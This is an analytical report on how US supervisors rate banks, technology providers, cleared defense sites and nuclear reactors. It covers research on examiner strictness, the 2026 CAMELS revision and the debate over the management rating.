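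Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4% in the sample. More strictly supervised banks received more downgrades, admitted more losses and paid out less in dividends. Those that failed did so about a year sooner, and their failures cost the insurance fund less. The reduction was roughly 9% of the bank's assets, compared with an average cost of 23% of assets. Stricter supervision also reduced lending.

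It seems that some banks stayed open only because their next examiner happened to be from the state. It is harder to decide whether they should have closed. The smaller losses favor strictness, since an insolvent bank can lose more money the longer it operates, but some of the banks that stayed open may have recovered. Tomy objects that the experiment shows the effects of stricter supervision but not how strict supervision should be. Examiners also influence banks through private warnings and formal orders, so the effect isn't necessarily due to the ratings. The sample contains only state-chartered banks rated 1 or 2 with less than $10 billion in assets, so the results may not apply to large banks.

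### The individual examiner

Differences between agencies could come from policy or training. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) looks for differences between individual examiners within one agency, the Federal Reserve. It uses data on 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. The ratings it studies are RFI ratings, not CAMELS ratings. RFI stands for risk management, financial condition and impact of nonbank subsidiaries, and its composite also runs from 1 to 5.

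The researchers first built a benchmark that predicts each rating from the company's previous rating, its size, and its equity, securities, loans and profits relative to its assets. These six inputs explain 72.5% of the variation in ratings. For listed companies, adding 28 more measures, some from the stock market, raised the figure only from 67.6% to 71.0%.

In slides for a 2026 conference, Beyhaghi and colleagues describe this as the share that public information explains. That overstates what an outsider could predict, because the benchmark includes the previous rating, which is confidential and a powerful predictor. A company whose last rating was one grade worse could expect a current rating about 0.68 grades worse, other things being equal. Public data alone would presumably explain less than 70%. Including the previous rating also hides some of the examiner's influence. If one examiner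 was too harsh last year and the next largely repeats the score, the benchmark counts the repeated harshness as predictable.

The researchers then rounded each prediction to a whole number and subtracted it from the actual rating to get a residual. A prediction of 2.3 rounds to 2, so if the examiner gives a 3, the residual is +1, or one grade tougher than expected. The residuals averaged 0.219 grades in absolute value. Since any mismatch is at least one full grade, examiners must have given the predicted rating at least 78% of the time.

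Beyhaghi and colleagues tested whether the mismatches contain private information by comparing examiners who had better and worse opportunities to gather it. The average mismatch was 0.033 grades smaller when the examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the company than when it was within 25 miles. It was 0.027 grades smaller for off-site examinations and 0.042 smaller at listed companies, about which the public already knows more. Working off-site made little difference at listed companies, which fits the idea that examiners who visit unlisted companies learn things they could not find elsewhere.

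The distance result also held when the researchers looked only at companies whose examiner had changed. The off-site result disappeared in that test, perhaps because few companies switched between on-site and off-site examinations. A rating that is further from the benchmark is not necessarily better informed. An examiner who works nearby may know more about local borrowers but may also be friendlier with the managers, and either could move a rating away from the benchmark.

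The study's clearest evidence of personal differences comes from using an examiner's average toughness at all the other companies they rated to predict their score at a given company. In the strictest version, which controlled for the year, the company and many financial measures, an examiner who was one grade tougher elsewhere was about 0.25 grades tougher at that company. Tough examiners did not tend to get companies that already had worse ratings, so the Federal Reserve's assignments probably don't explain the result.

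A full grade would be an enormous difference between two examiners' averages. If their averages differed by 0.2 grades, the estimate implies that their ratings of the same company would differ by about 0.05 grades on average, equivalent to one extra one-grade downgrade in every 20 examinations. With no other controls, an examiner's record explained only about 2% of the variation in the residuals. That may be too low, because an average over a few examinations is a noisy measure of an examiner's toughness. Still, it suggests that lasting personal harshness accounts for only a small part of the disagreement between examiners and the benchmark, though it can still cause an individual bank to get a 3.

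### What the residual contains

Beyhaghi and colleagues treat the residual as a mixture of private information and judgment. Tomy argues that it contains more than that, and uses a short model to show why. Suppose a rating R depends on accounts X, private findings Z and everything else, u:

R = α + βX + γZ + u

Here α is a constant, and β and γ measure how strongly the accounts and the private findings affect the rating. Researchers can't observe Z, so they have to estimate the equation without it. What remains is approximately

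residual = γ(Z − kX) + u, where k = Cov(X, Z) / Var(X)

The number k measures how closely the private findings follow the accounts. If examiners often discover careless lending at banks with low profits, low profits will predict part of that discovery in the regression. The residual omits that part, even though the examiner had to read loan files to find it, which makes the residual too small a measure of private information. But u includes the examiner's temperament, useful public data that the benchmark left out, and error, all of which make it too large.

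Tomy recommended putting the accounts and the signs of private access into a single equation, and the May 2026 version of the paper includes this check. The effect of distance falls from 0.022 to 0.015 grades for companies farther away than the median, while the effect of being listed hardly changes. The main pattern holds, but the check cannot separate a well-founded suspicion from a bad mood, because both remain in the part the equation doesn't explain.

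What happened to the companies afterward might help separate the effect of the information behind a rating from the effect of a harsh examiner. In the year after a rating one grade tougher than predicted, a company had about 5.9% fewer assets than it otherwise would have, and its ratio of equity to assets was 0.3 percentage points higher. These estimates barely changed when the researchers adjusted for each examiner's usual toughness. They concluded that companies were responding to information and not just to harsh examiners.

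That conclusion is too strong. Kiser and colleagues' objection to the lending studies also applies here, since a company with hidden problems may shrink whatever its rating. Adjusting for an examiner's usual toughness also does not remove any harshness specific to one visit.

Tough ratings were not followed by more bad loans. The examiners may have found real problems that the companies then fixed, in which case the ratings worked. Or there may have been nothing wrong, and the companies gave up growth for no reason. Both explanations predict a smaller company with more capital and an ordinary number of bad loans.

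When a company's rating was one grade more lenient than predicted, its bad loans then rose by 0.1% of assets, compared with an average level of 1.3%. This does not fit well with the information theory, because if examiners were lenient after learning something reassuring, those companies should have had fewer bad loans than their accounts suggested. Leniency may have allowed risks to grow, as Beyhaghi and colleagues suggest. But a company can get a more lenient rating than predicted only if the benchmark predicted a 2 or worse, so the lenient group probably had weaker accounts to begin with.

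### Lenient and strict years

Examiners as a group also seem to change their standards over time. Beyhaghi and colleagues averaged the residuals for each year and found that ratings were most lenient during the 2008 crisis, by 0.28 grades, and strictest in 2014, by 0.08 grades, after Congress had tightened banking law. Ratings became lenient again in the years before the bank failures of 2023. The paper summarizes this as leniency before a crisis and strictness after it, although ratings were most lenient during one.

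Part of that low point may be an artifact of the benchmark, which applies one formula to the whole period. When profits collapse, the formula immediately predicts much worse ratings, but examiners may need several months to reach the same conclusion, and this delay would look like leniency. The researchers tried to rule out an unstable benchmark by checking whether the effects of distance and off-site work changed between periods. The effect of distance was stable, but the effect of off-site work changed. Neither check tests the assumption in doubt, that the link between a company's accounts and its expected rating stayed the same.

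Separate evidence points to leniency in good times. Correia and colleagues found that the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed historically low from 2000 to 2007, while credit was growing unusually fast. Good accounts during a boom could justify good ratings under the official definitions, so examiners may have followed the scale correctly and still missed the danger. Two crises are also too few to establish a regular cycle.

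The timing of strict ratings could affect more than individual banks. Gaul and Jones found that a rise in the share of high-risk ratings led to less lending and higher unemployment in later quarters. A worsening economy could produce all three, so ratings may be only part of the cause. But if examiners become strict mainly after the damage has happened, they restrain banks when borrowers most need credit.

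### Noise or useful judgment

*Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case that ratings are subjective. It finds that examiners' decisions differ substantially from algorithmic benchmarks, and that knowing who the examiner is helps to predict the rating even when the bank's fundamentals are the same. It also finds that this discretion has a large and lasting effect on banks' capital and supply of credit.

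Such differences undermine one of the main reasons for having a scale. Bergin and Stiroh describe ratings as a way to make supervisors' judgments rigorous and consistent across firms and over time. If one examiner gives a 2 and another gives a 3 on the same evidence, the ratings will seem more consistent than they are.

The usual reply is that the extra information in ratings comes from examiners' judgment. An algorithm that uses only the accounts can't detect that a chief lending officer avoids certain questions, or that nobody on the board understands the bank's largest investment. If examiners had to follow the algorithm, they would disagree less, but the government would learn nothing new from the inspections it paid for. The improvement in the short list of endangered banks, from about 30% correct to about 50%, is good evidence that ratings contain extra information.

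That evidence supports keeping examiners, but it doesn't justify every difference between them, because examiners can gather confidential evidence and still weigh it inconsistently. Agarwal and colleagues have the stronger argument about the part of a rating that stays the same when an examiner moves between banks, since a fact about one bank can't explain why the same examiner is also harsh at the others.

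An agency could measure the examiner's influence more directly by having two examiners score the same complete file. Any disagreement would then come from judgment, because both would have the same information. The test would miss differences in what each might have discovered during a visit, but it would show how often the choice of examiner determines whether a bank near the line gets a 2 or a 3. A supervisor of compute operators would probably need such a test from the beginning. The Federal Reserve study could detect tough examiners only because it had thousands of ratings to compare, and it would take decades to collect that many from a handful of operators.

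## The dispute over the weight of management

Examiners rate a bank's management from interviews, board minutes and their own impression of the people in charge. This rating probably depends more on the examiner than the capital rating does, because examiners assessing capital at least start from the same ratio. Banks have complained about the management component for years, and much of the 2026 revision concerns it.

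### Special consideration and specialty reviews

Under the 1996 text, examiners must give management "special consideration" when they assign the composite rating. The text sets no numerical weight, so one examiner can treat management as a tiebreaker between a 2 and a 3 while another lets it determine the composite alone. The emphasis is sensible enough, since managers choose the loans, the funding and the controls, and poor choices may eventually damage every other component.

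Findings from specialty reviews, such as reviews of money laundering controls, add to management's weight. According to the May Federal Register notice, examiners often include these findings in the management rating, and the findings can contribute to downgrades even when they don't reflect a material financial risk.

Suppose a bank sent the government dozens of reports of suspicious transactions several weeks late but lost no money. The examiner in charge may still see the delays as evidence that managers don't know what their staff are doing, lower the management rating to 3 and then, citing special consideration, lower the composite too. Late reports about customers' transactions would then have changed a score that other officials read as a measure of the bank's overall soundness. The examiner would argue that the same managers oversee lending, and that people who miss one legal deadline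 for months may be missing others.

### What the agencies found in 25 years of ratings

When the agencies analyzed ratings from 2000 to 2025, their results suggested that management had influenced the composite rating more than any other component, particularly in recent years. The Federal Register notice reports this in one sentence. It gives no coefficients, yearly figures or breakdown by agency or bank size, and does not explain how the agencies measured influence.

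The finding fits the banks' complaint, but it could also appear if examiners weighed all six components equally. In a good year, 90 out of 100 banks might have a 2 for every financial component and differ only in management. Among those 90, management would account for all the differences in the composite that the components can explain. Most banks' finances were healthy for much of the decade before 2025, which might be why management mattered most in recent years.

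The composite can also influence the management rating. An examiner who has already decided that a bank deserves a composite of 3 may mark management down to match, and the 1996 list of management factors makes this easy because it includes the bank's overall performance. Instead of their sentence, the agencies could more usefully have reported how many banks had satisfactory scores for everything except management, and how many of those got a composite of 3.

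### The banks' case

The banks' main argument is that examiners use the management rating to impose their own wishes on banks. *Shifting Sands in Supervision*, published by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobbying group for large banks, calls the rating uniquely subjective. It argues that a bank that disobeys an examiner's instructions on how to run its business can receive an unsatisfactory score however strong its finances are. The institute also objects that a tool meant for supervisors' internal use now carries binding consequences.

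The complaint predates the current regulators. In 2019 the institute's president, Greg Baer, told the Senate Banking Committee that CAMELS should be "rethought entirely" to favor objective standards, according to regreport.info's *In Senate hearing, bank lobbyist urges ‘rethinking’ of regulators’ CAMELS rating system* (2019). According to LexBlog, the usual complaint is that a bank was downgraded over documentation, governance or compliance procedures although it remained financially strong.

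Banks also object to double counting. Under the 1996 text, examiners consider managers' ability to "identify, measure, monitor, and control" risks when they rate the other components as well as when they rate management. If a bank's cash forecasts are poor, an examiner can count that defect three times, by lowering the liquidity rating, lowering the management rating because managers allowed the poor forecasts, and then giving management extra weight in the composite.

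The double counting is visible in the text. The claim about paperwork is harder to assess because ratings are secret, and neither the banks nor the agencies have published a count of sound banks that examiners marked down for trivial reasons. The institute goes too far when it says one would expect a bank with strong financial performance to be well managed, because fast-growing lenders often report excellent profits for several years before their loans go bad.

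The institute wants regulators to abolish the management component or replace it with one for material operational risks and internal controls. The replacement would cover only weaknesses that may hurt a bank's finances. The rest of the industry has made similar requests, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*. A supervisor of compute operators couldn't easily take this advice, because a rating of customer screening and security would depend largely on the kind of judgment banks want to remove.

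### What the May 2026 draft would change

According to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), the system covers more than 8,500 institutions. For all of them, the draft would delete the sentence on special consideration. The FFIEC reasoned that examiners could read the sentence as making the other components less important. The change is smaller than it looks, because examiners could still weight some components more than others. An examiner who thinks management is the main problem at a bank could still emphasize it, but would have to justify this from the bank's own condition.

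The material financial risk threshold for poor management scores matters more. Only the definition of a 3 makes exceptions to it, for unreliable reporting, unprotected assets and significant violations of law. The definitions of a 4 and a 5 cover only practices that create material financial risk. A bank that seriously broke the law without endangering its finances would therefore seem to get no worse than a 3 for management, unless the likely fine was itself a material risk.

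Of the management factors the draft drops, responsiveness to auditors and supervisors is the most relevant to the complaint about disobedience. Under the 1996 list, an examiner can lower the score because managers ignored earlier recommendations, even unimportant ones. But it is also useful to know whether managers ignore their own auditors, and the draft removes that evidence too.

The draft's limits on unlisted factors leave an exception for evolving business practices, and the council asked commenters what should count as evolving. The speed of modern withdrawals is a good test case. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023, much faster than in earlier bank runs. Under the draft, an examiner who worried about this in 2021 could have raised it, but would have had to show that it was critical before a run that fast had happened.

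The draft is inconsistent on specialty reviews. Under the council's summary, significant violations of law found in these reviews could affect ratings even without financial harm, but the proposed text of the rating system omits this ground. An examiner could probably still give a 3, because the management definitions allow that score for significant violations. But a bank appealing a 3 over its money laundering controls could easily argue that the text on specialty reviews doesn't include such violations as a ground.

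To reduce double counting, the draft replaces general language about managing risk with specific practices in every component except management. For liquidity, examiners would consider contingency plans and cash forecasts instead of managers' overall capability. Some overlap would remain, because poor forecasts would count under liquidity and could count again under management, which still covers the control of all material financial risks. *FFIEC proposes first major CAMELS overhaul in 30 years* (Hall, 2026) reports that Comptroller Gould said in May that the proposal did not go far enough on this point. It also reports that the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, supported the proposal, while state regulators urged balance.

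### The December announcement and the August rule

When the FFIEC announced the final version in December, its chair, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve, said that clear and specific factors would help supervisors and banks focus on material risks. The announcement does not list any changes from the May draft, and it does not show whether the council defined material financial risk, restored any of the deleted factors or reduced the remaining overlap.

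The OCC still has to issue its own proposal, so Gould can ask for more on double counting. But if the OCC goes further than the other agencies, a national bank and a state bank could get different scores on the same facts, under a system that is supposed to be uniform.

The OCC and the FDIC had already applied the same idea to written findings and enforcement in their August rule. The rule is consistent with the October 2025 proposal but clarifies how the agencies will use their powers, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026). Sanneh reported that the rule also limits supervisory lookbacks, so supervisors have less scope to reopen a bank's past conduct.

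The August rule and the May draft reinforce each other. Until now, an examiner could write up a weak control, find at the next visit that the bank had done nothing about it, and cite the inaction when lowering the management score. For banks under the OCC and the FDIC, the rule makes it harder to write up the weak control. The draft would also make it harder to lower the score for inaction, because responsiveness would no longer be a listed factor.

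The two documents use different tests, though. To call a practice unsafe under the rule, the agencies must generally show actual or likely material harm to the bank, or a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The draft requires only "material financial risk" and does not define the term, so an examiner could read it to include a disaster that is possible but unlikely. The Bank Policy Institute wants regulators to apply ratings consistently with the standards for matters requiring attention, which would favor a narrower reading.

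### Five 2s and a 3

A hypothetical bank has $100 million of capital and a rating of 2 for every component except management, which the examiner has yet to score. One employee in its payments department can both create and approve wire transfers. The bank's internal auditors reported this 18 months ago, and managers have not fixed it, though no money is missing.

Under the 1996 text, the examiner can give management a 3 because the control is weak and managers ignored the auditors. The guide limits allow a composite of either 2 or 3. A 2 is meant for banks whose managers are able and willing to correct weaknesses, and 18 months of inaction is evidence that these managers are not. The text also gives management special consideration, so the examiner could defend a 3, although many would choose a 2 for a bank in such good financial condition.

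Under the draft, the outcome depends on how much the employee could send. If the payment system limits each person to moving $200,000 a day, and someone else checks the accounts every evening, the bank could lose only a tiny fraction of its capital. If the employee could send $60 million before anyone noticed, the bank could lose more than half its capital.

| Text and facts | Management | Composite |
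|---|---|---|
| 1996 text | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| May draft, exposure of $200,000 | Probably 2 | 2 |
| May draft, $60 million counted as material financial risk | 3 | Probably 3 |
| May draft, $60 million counted only as a failure to safeguard assets | 3 | Probably 2 |

The third row is surprising for a revision that is supposed to reduce management's influence. The draft's definition of a composite 3 includes inadequate risk management that results in material financial risk, while any weaknesses at a bank rated 2 generally do not create such risk. An examiner who uses material financial risk to justify a 3 for management has therefore nearly justified a composite 3 as well. Poor management scores would become rarer, but those that remained would be more likely to worsen the composite.

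The fourth row would also matter to the bank, even though its composite there is satisfactory, because a 3 for management ends its "well managed" status whatever the composite is. Deleting special consideration would therefore not help it. In May the council asked whether a 3 for management should be rare when every other component is satisfactory, and whether examiners should have to give additional justification for one. Such a rule would have protected this bank from a hasty downgrade, but it would also have discouraged careful examiners from acting before the money disappeared.

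### The early warnings that might disappear

Clifford Rossi, a University of Maryland professor and former chief risk officer of Citigroup's consumer lending group, argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (2026) that the draft's reduced scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future problems. According to Starling Insights, he also told American Banker that the changes could undercut the improvements in risk management since the 2008 crisis. Part of that concern is about the standing of risk managers inside banks, who find it easier to win arguments with their colleagues when a supervisor will grade the result.

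The objection is mainly about timing. In Bank Director's *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*, the adviser Josh White says that the components examiners can quantify tend to lag behind a bank's problems. He worries about technology failures and the sudden departure of a chief executive, neither of which would show up in last quarter's accounts. Morgan Lewis reported that some early comment letters described materiality itself as a lagging indicator, and that one suggestion was a separate rating for technology. Senators John Hickenlooper and Elizabeth Warren made a similar argument in an August letter, covered in Starling Insights' *US Senators Push Back Against CAMELS Reforms* (2026). They want supervisors to address emerging risks before they become material, and warned that the draft could cause more bank failures.

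The agencies conceded part of this in their May notice. They acknowledged that managers may neglect controls that no longer affect ratings, and that a bank could suffer losses if it fixes a risk too late. They also accepted that ratings might become less informative, but called this unlikely. They expected the costs to be modest but published no estimate.

Rossi's warning applies less to some components than to others. The draft would still allow a 3 for asset quality if a bank's lending practices were inadequate, and a 3 for liquidity if it had significant weaknesses in managing its funds. Neither definition requires the examiner to show material financial risk, although the draft makes such risk a predominant consideration in every rating. The draft would weaken supervision more for problems that don't belong to any one financial component, such as poor computer security or a board that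 cannot control a powerful chief executive. Examiners could still record those problems under management, but they would need to link them to financial risk before giving a 3.

The undefined threshold, which banks and supervisors both criticized, makes that connection harder to judge in advance. A cautious examiner could call almost anything a material risk, and supervisors can't be sure that a score will be upheld on appeal.

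### Silicon Valley Bank as a test

Both sides can cite Silicon Valley Bank. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve found that supervisors had rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 through 2021, although they had repeatedly observed weak risk management. In August 2022 they rated its parent company Deficient-1 for governance and controls. They did not issue a finding on the bank's interest rate risk models until November 2022. They planned to lower its rating for that risk, but the bank failed before they had finished doing so, with its composite rating still satisfactory.

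Banks can point out that examiners criticized plenty without acting on the danger that mattered. The parent had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, yet the bank's large holdings of long-term bonds and its uninsured deposits had not led to a poor composite rating. A supervisor focused on material financial risk might have put those two facts first.

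But supervisors also formally recorded serious problems in governance before they did in other areas. Two of the factors that the draft drops, responsiveness and management depth, were relevant. The bank was slow to fix the problems examiners found, and it had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. By that summer, rising interest rates had caused large unrealized losses on its bonds, so examiners could probably have proved a material risk, as the draft requires. That would have been much harder in 2021, when the bank could still have changed its investments cheaply. The 1996 text allowed examiners to act then, but they still rated management satisfactory. Its broader criteria were therefore not enough alone, and narrower ones would have given hesitant examiners another reason to wait.

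### Better measurement, and the question of purpose

Stephen Scott accepts that management ratings are unreliable but disagrees with the banks about the remedy. *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management* (Scott, 2026) proposes that regulators work with others to develop evidence protocols, analytical frameworks and illustrative metrics for rating management fairly, consistently and early. A protocol might require every examiner to record how long serious audit findings stay open, how often managers override their own lending policy, and whether the board received bad news on time. Two examiners could still weigh this evidence differently, but both would have the same evidence. Banks would also learn what the metrics were, and some would close audit findings quickly without fixing much.

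Measurement alone cannot settle how good management has to be. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, argues that nobody has answered that question for supervision in general. He explains that Congress never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. The standard can't be perfect safety, because a bank with no risk could hold only assets such as government bonds and would not lend to households or businesses. For much of banking history, supervisors decided the balance between lending and risk case by case. The agencies now express their considered view of that balance in detailed capital and liquidity rules, so it is unclear what supervisors should demand from a bank that follows them.

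Tarullo answers that regulators can't directly measure a bank's risk of failure, so they regulate substitutes such as its capital. A bank can meet the limits on these substitutes while its risk grows, especially if outsiders can't understand its balance sheet or one line of business is expanding quickly. He therefore argues that supervisors should look for activities that undermine those limits, intentionally or not, to preserve the balance the rules were meant to strike.

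This principle would help define "material financial risk" in management ratings. An outdated manual would rarely qualify. Unreliable interest rate models would qualify even at a profitable bank with good capital ratios, because the bank could be taking far more risk than its capital was meant to cover. The examiner would have to explain how the weakness could make the bank's ratios misleading, but wouldn't have to wait for a loss. Examiners could still disagree about the size of the hidden risk.

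Tarullo doubts that supervisors, as now organized, can perform this role reliably. The weaknesses at the banks that failed in 2023 persisted under appointees of both parties, and agency leaders find it hard to monitor what examiners do. When leaders respond by standardizing the work, they may discourage the judgment that makes supervision useful and also burden banks with unnecessary demands. Scott's protocols and the draft's requirement to document every unlisted factor could both have this effect. An examiner with a vague worry about a fast-growing bank will find it easier to complete the standard list than to defend the worry to a superior. Tarullo suggests that AI may eventually be the best way to ease these problems, and that supervisors may come to need it anyway because banks increasingly use it to manage their own risks.

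## Existing ratings for technology firms, cleared sites and reactors

American supervisors already grade several things other than a firm's finances. Bank agencies grade computer operations, the Defense Department grades security at contractors' sites, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades reactors. These agencies differ in how much they leave to an inspector's judgment, who sees the result and what a bad grade leads to.

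### The information technology rating

The FFIEC issued the Uniform Rating System for Information Technology in January 1999, and examiners still use it. They assess national banks' computing, including cybersecurity, in every 12- to 18-month examination cycle, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). They use the same system for outside companies that provide technology services to banks.

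Examiners score four components from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The Federal Reserve's *Rating Systems—Information Technology* describes each score in words, and the table gives a shortened description of a 3.

| Component | What examiners assess | Typical signs of a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Whether the firm's own auditors find problems and tell the board | Auditors may lack independence, and nobody may be tracking repairs |
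| Management | How directors and managers plan, control risks and oversee suppliers | Managers often take too long to fix known problems |
| Development and acquisition | How the firm builds, buys and changes its systems | Projects often run late or over budget |
| Support and delivery | Daily operations, security and recovery from failures | The firm tests its recovery plan, but recovery often fails |

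As with CAMELS, examiners set the composite rating by judgment, but audit has a special role. If a firm's auditors do inadequate work, examiners can't readily verify that its systems are sound, so the composite should normally be 3 or worse. This is nearly a cap, although "normally" leaves examiners some room. The audit score also affects how much work examiners must do themselves. They can rely heavily on the firm's auditors when the score is 1, must be cautious about relying on them at 3, and can't rely on them at 4 or 5.

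The definitions contain no numerical thresholds. For support and delivery, a firm whose attempts to recover its systems are "frequently unsuccessful" gets a 3, and one that is "typically unable" to recover them gets a 4. A firm that failed three tests out of five could fit either description. The FFIEC told examiners in a footnote that they would probably find conditions matching two or more scores.

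State practice can add more variation. The Michigan Office of Credit Unions' *URSIT Ratings* (2018), part of a state examiners' manual, describes a component score of 1 as performance significantly above average. Not all firms can meet that standard at once, whereas the federal descriptions would allow every firm to earn a 1.

A bad technology rating doesn't necessarily lower a bank's CAMELS scores. Morgan Lewis describes it as an optional specialty rating, which the May 2026 draft would leave in place. If regulators made technology a separate CAMELS component, as one comment on the draft suggested, examiners could lower a bank's score for unreliable computers without showing a threat to its finances. But the new component would overlap with the management component, and the FDIC would have to decide how much a seventh score should affect the price of deposit insurance.

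### Technology providers and cloud companies

The Bank Service Company Act lets the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, as if the banks did the work themselves. In a 2023 report on cloud computing, the US Treasury explained that this power does not extend to the provider as a whole. The act therefore gives examiners no authority over machines that a cloud company rents to an AI developer.

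The agencies choose providers by how critical their services are, how many banks use them and how large those banks' assets are. The *Federal Regulatory Agencies’ Administrative Guidelines* (2012), which the OCC still cites, sort providers into three risk groups. Examiners fully examine the riskiest group every 24 months, the middle group every 36 and the rest every 48, with at least one shorter review during each cycle. Even the riskiest provider can therefore go longer between full examinations than a bank.

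If a provider has several data centers, examiners visit its headquarters and choose which centers to visit based on the risk to client banks. This keeps the work manageable, but the provider's rating may depend on which centers they choose. The agencies can't charge the provider for the examination.

The provider's directors or senior managers receive the report and the rating. Client banks can request the open section of the report if they had a contract with the provider on the examination date. The agencies send them that section automatically if the composite is 4 or 5, according to *ROE Distribution*, a page from the FFIEC's examination handbook, so a bank that receives it without asking can guess that its provider was rated poorly. Recipients may not publish any part of the report.

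This warns the customers who most need a warning, but they may not be able to act on it quickly. Financial firms told the Treasury that moving a complex system to another cloud company, or back in-house, would usually take months or years.

Examiners have inspected at least one large cloud company. In April 2019 the Federal Reserve visited an Amazon facility in Virginia and paid special attention to its resilience and backup systems. When officials later asked for more documents, Amazon wanted to know how they would store and use its data, who would have access and for how long, according to Banking Dive's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

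*Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, calls a 2019 visit to Amazon Web Services the first formal examination of a cloud provider. This is apparently the same visit. The article also reports that the Federal Reserve wanted more staff to examine firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The results are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon received a rating or what it was.

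Regulators are still trying to strengthen this oversight. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 11 September that they had proposed closer supervision of the companies that run banks' main account systems. The regulators complained that these companies sometimes give banks too little information and can disrupt banks' attempts to check them.

### Security grades for cleared sites

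The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) reviews security at companies cleared for classified work. It gives each site one of five grades: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process* calls the method "compliance-first", meaning that inspectors check whether a site meets the basic rules before they give credit for anything beyond them.

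A site that meets the basic standard is in "general conformity". According to a DCSA briefing, it must have no critical vulnerabilities, no systemic serious vulnerabilities and no serious security issues. The limit on isolated serious vulnerabilities is zero for a site that stores no classified material, one for a site that stores some, and two for a site that also has classified computer systems. More can go wrong at a more complex site, so a higher limit is fairer, but a failure there may also do more damage.

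DCSA then gives the site a score.

| Result of the basic check | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| General conformity | Superior | 151–160 |
| General conformity | Commendable | 131–150 |
| General conformity | Satisfactory | 100–130 |
| Not in general conformity | Satisfactory | 90 |
| Not in general conformity | Marginal | 70 |
| Not in general conformity | Unsatisfactory | 50 |

A site in general conformity starts with 100 points and can earn up to 60 more for good practices. A site that fails the basic check can't make up for it with good practices, though it can still get a satisfactory grade.

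The scores are precise, but inspectors must still decide whether a problem is serious and whether it is systemic. Suppose three former employees' badges still open a secure room at a site with classified computers. One inspector might call this one isolated lapse, which the limit allows, and give a score of at least 100. Another might conclude that the site has no reliable way to cancel badges, call the problem systemic, and give a score of at most 90.

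DCSA used to give a conforming site an overall grade equal to the lowest of its four category grades. The categories in DCSA (2021) were implementation of the security rules, management support, security awareness, and involvement in the wider security community. A site that was superior in three categories and satisfactory in the fourth was satisfactory overall.

Since October 2024 the total score has determined the grade. The new method rewards contractors for more of what they do well, but strength in one area can apparently compensate for an ordinary performance in another, so a high grade no longer guarantees that a site is strong in every category. DCSA said it was responding to feedback from industry, not to systemic errors in its ratings.

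A contractor that receives a failing grade can lose its classified business. ISI Defense, which sells compliance services and so benefits when contractors worry, warns that a site with a low grade can sometimes lose its clearance. The government can also suspend a contractor's eligibility for new classified work until the contractor fixes the problem. Officials appear to make these decisions case by case.

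The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Industrial Security* (2026) that DCSA conducted more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented more than 800 security violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities. That is about one open vulnerability for every four or five reviews. The low rate could mean that most contractors are careful or fix problems quickly, but it could also mean that inspectors miss a lot. GAO concluded that the Defense Department needed better risk management in this program.

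### Reactor indicators and the action matrix

Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, the NRC assesses every operating reactor each quarter using performance indicators and inspection findings. Plant owners calculate and report the indicators, and the NRC validates them.

One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns. It is green at up to three shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, white above that, and yellow or red for still worse results. The NRC gives inspectors' findings the same colors, with green for very low safety or security significance, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high.

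For many findings, the color depends on how much a flaw raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. A finding is white when the increase exceeds one in a million, yellow above 10 in a million and red above 100 in a million. Suppose a broken backup pump raises the chance by 20 in a million for each year it stays broken. If the owner repairs it after three months, the increase is 5 in a million and the finding is white, but if the repair takes a year, the finding is yellow.

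The thresholds are fixed, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how other equipment would perform and whether operators could repair the pump during an emergency, so the owner and the NRC can agree on the facts about the pump and still disagree about the color.

The NRC uses the colors to place each reactor in one of five columns of its action matrix. The column names below come from the NRC inspection manual, and the triggers are simplified.

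| Column | Name | Typical results | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensee response | All green | Normal inspections |
| 2 | Regulatory response | One or two white | Extra inspection by the regional office |
| 3 | Degraded performance | One yellow, or several white in related areas | Broader extra inspection |
| 4 | Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | One red, several yellow, or a long-lasting problem | Major inspection and attention from headquarters |
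| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Safety margins are no longer acceptable | The reactor may not operate |

A "cornerstone" is one of seven areas the process covers, such as emergency preparedness or security. Officials can depart from the matrix only by following a separate procedure. When inspectors finalize a finding worse than green, the regional office can notify the owner of a change of column without waiting for the next quarter, according to another NRC document.

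The results are public. *Reactor Performance* (2024), by the antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear, lists each reactor's column for every quarter from late 2000 to the end of 2023. No outsider could compile a similar list of banks' CAMELS ratings.

### Why the NRC replaced its earlier scores

Before 2000 the NRC used the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance. Officials scored each plant in four to seven broad categories about once every two years. Plant owners complained that the scores were subjective, and the NRC had trouble proving otherwise because it had no fixed thresholds.

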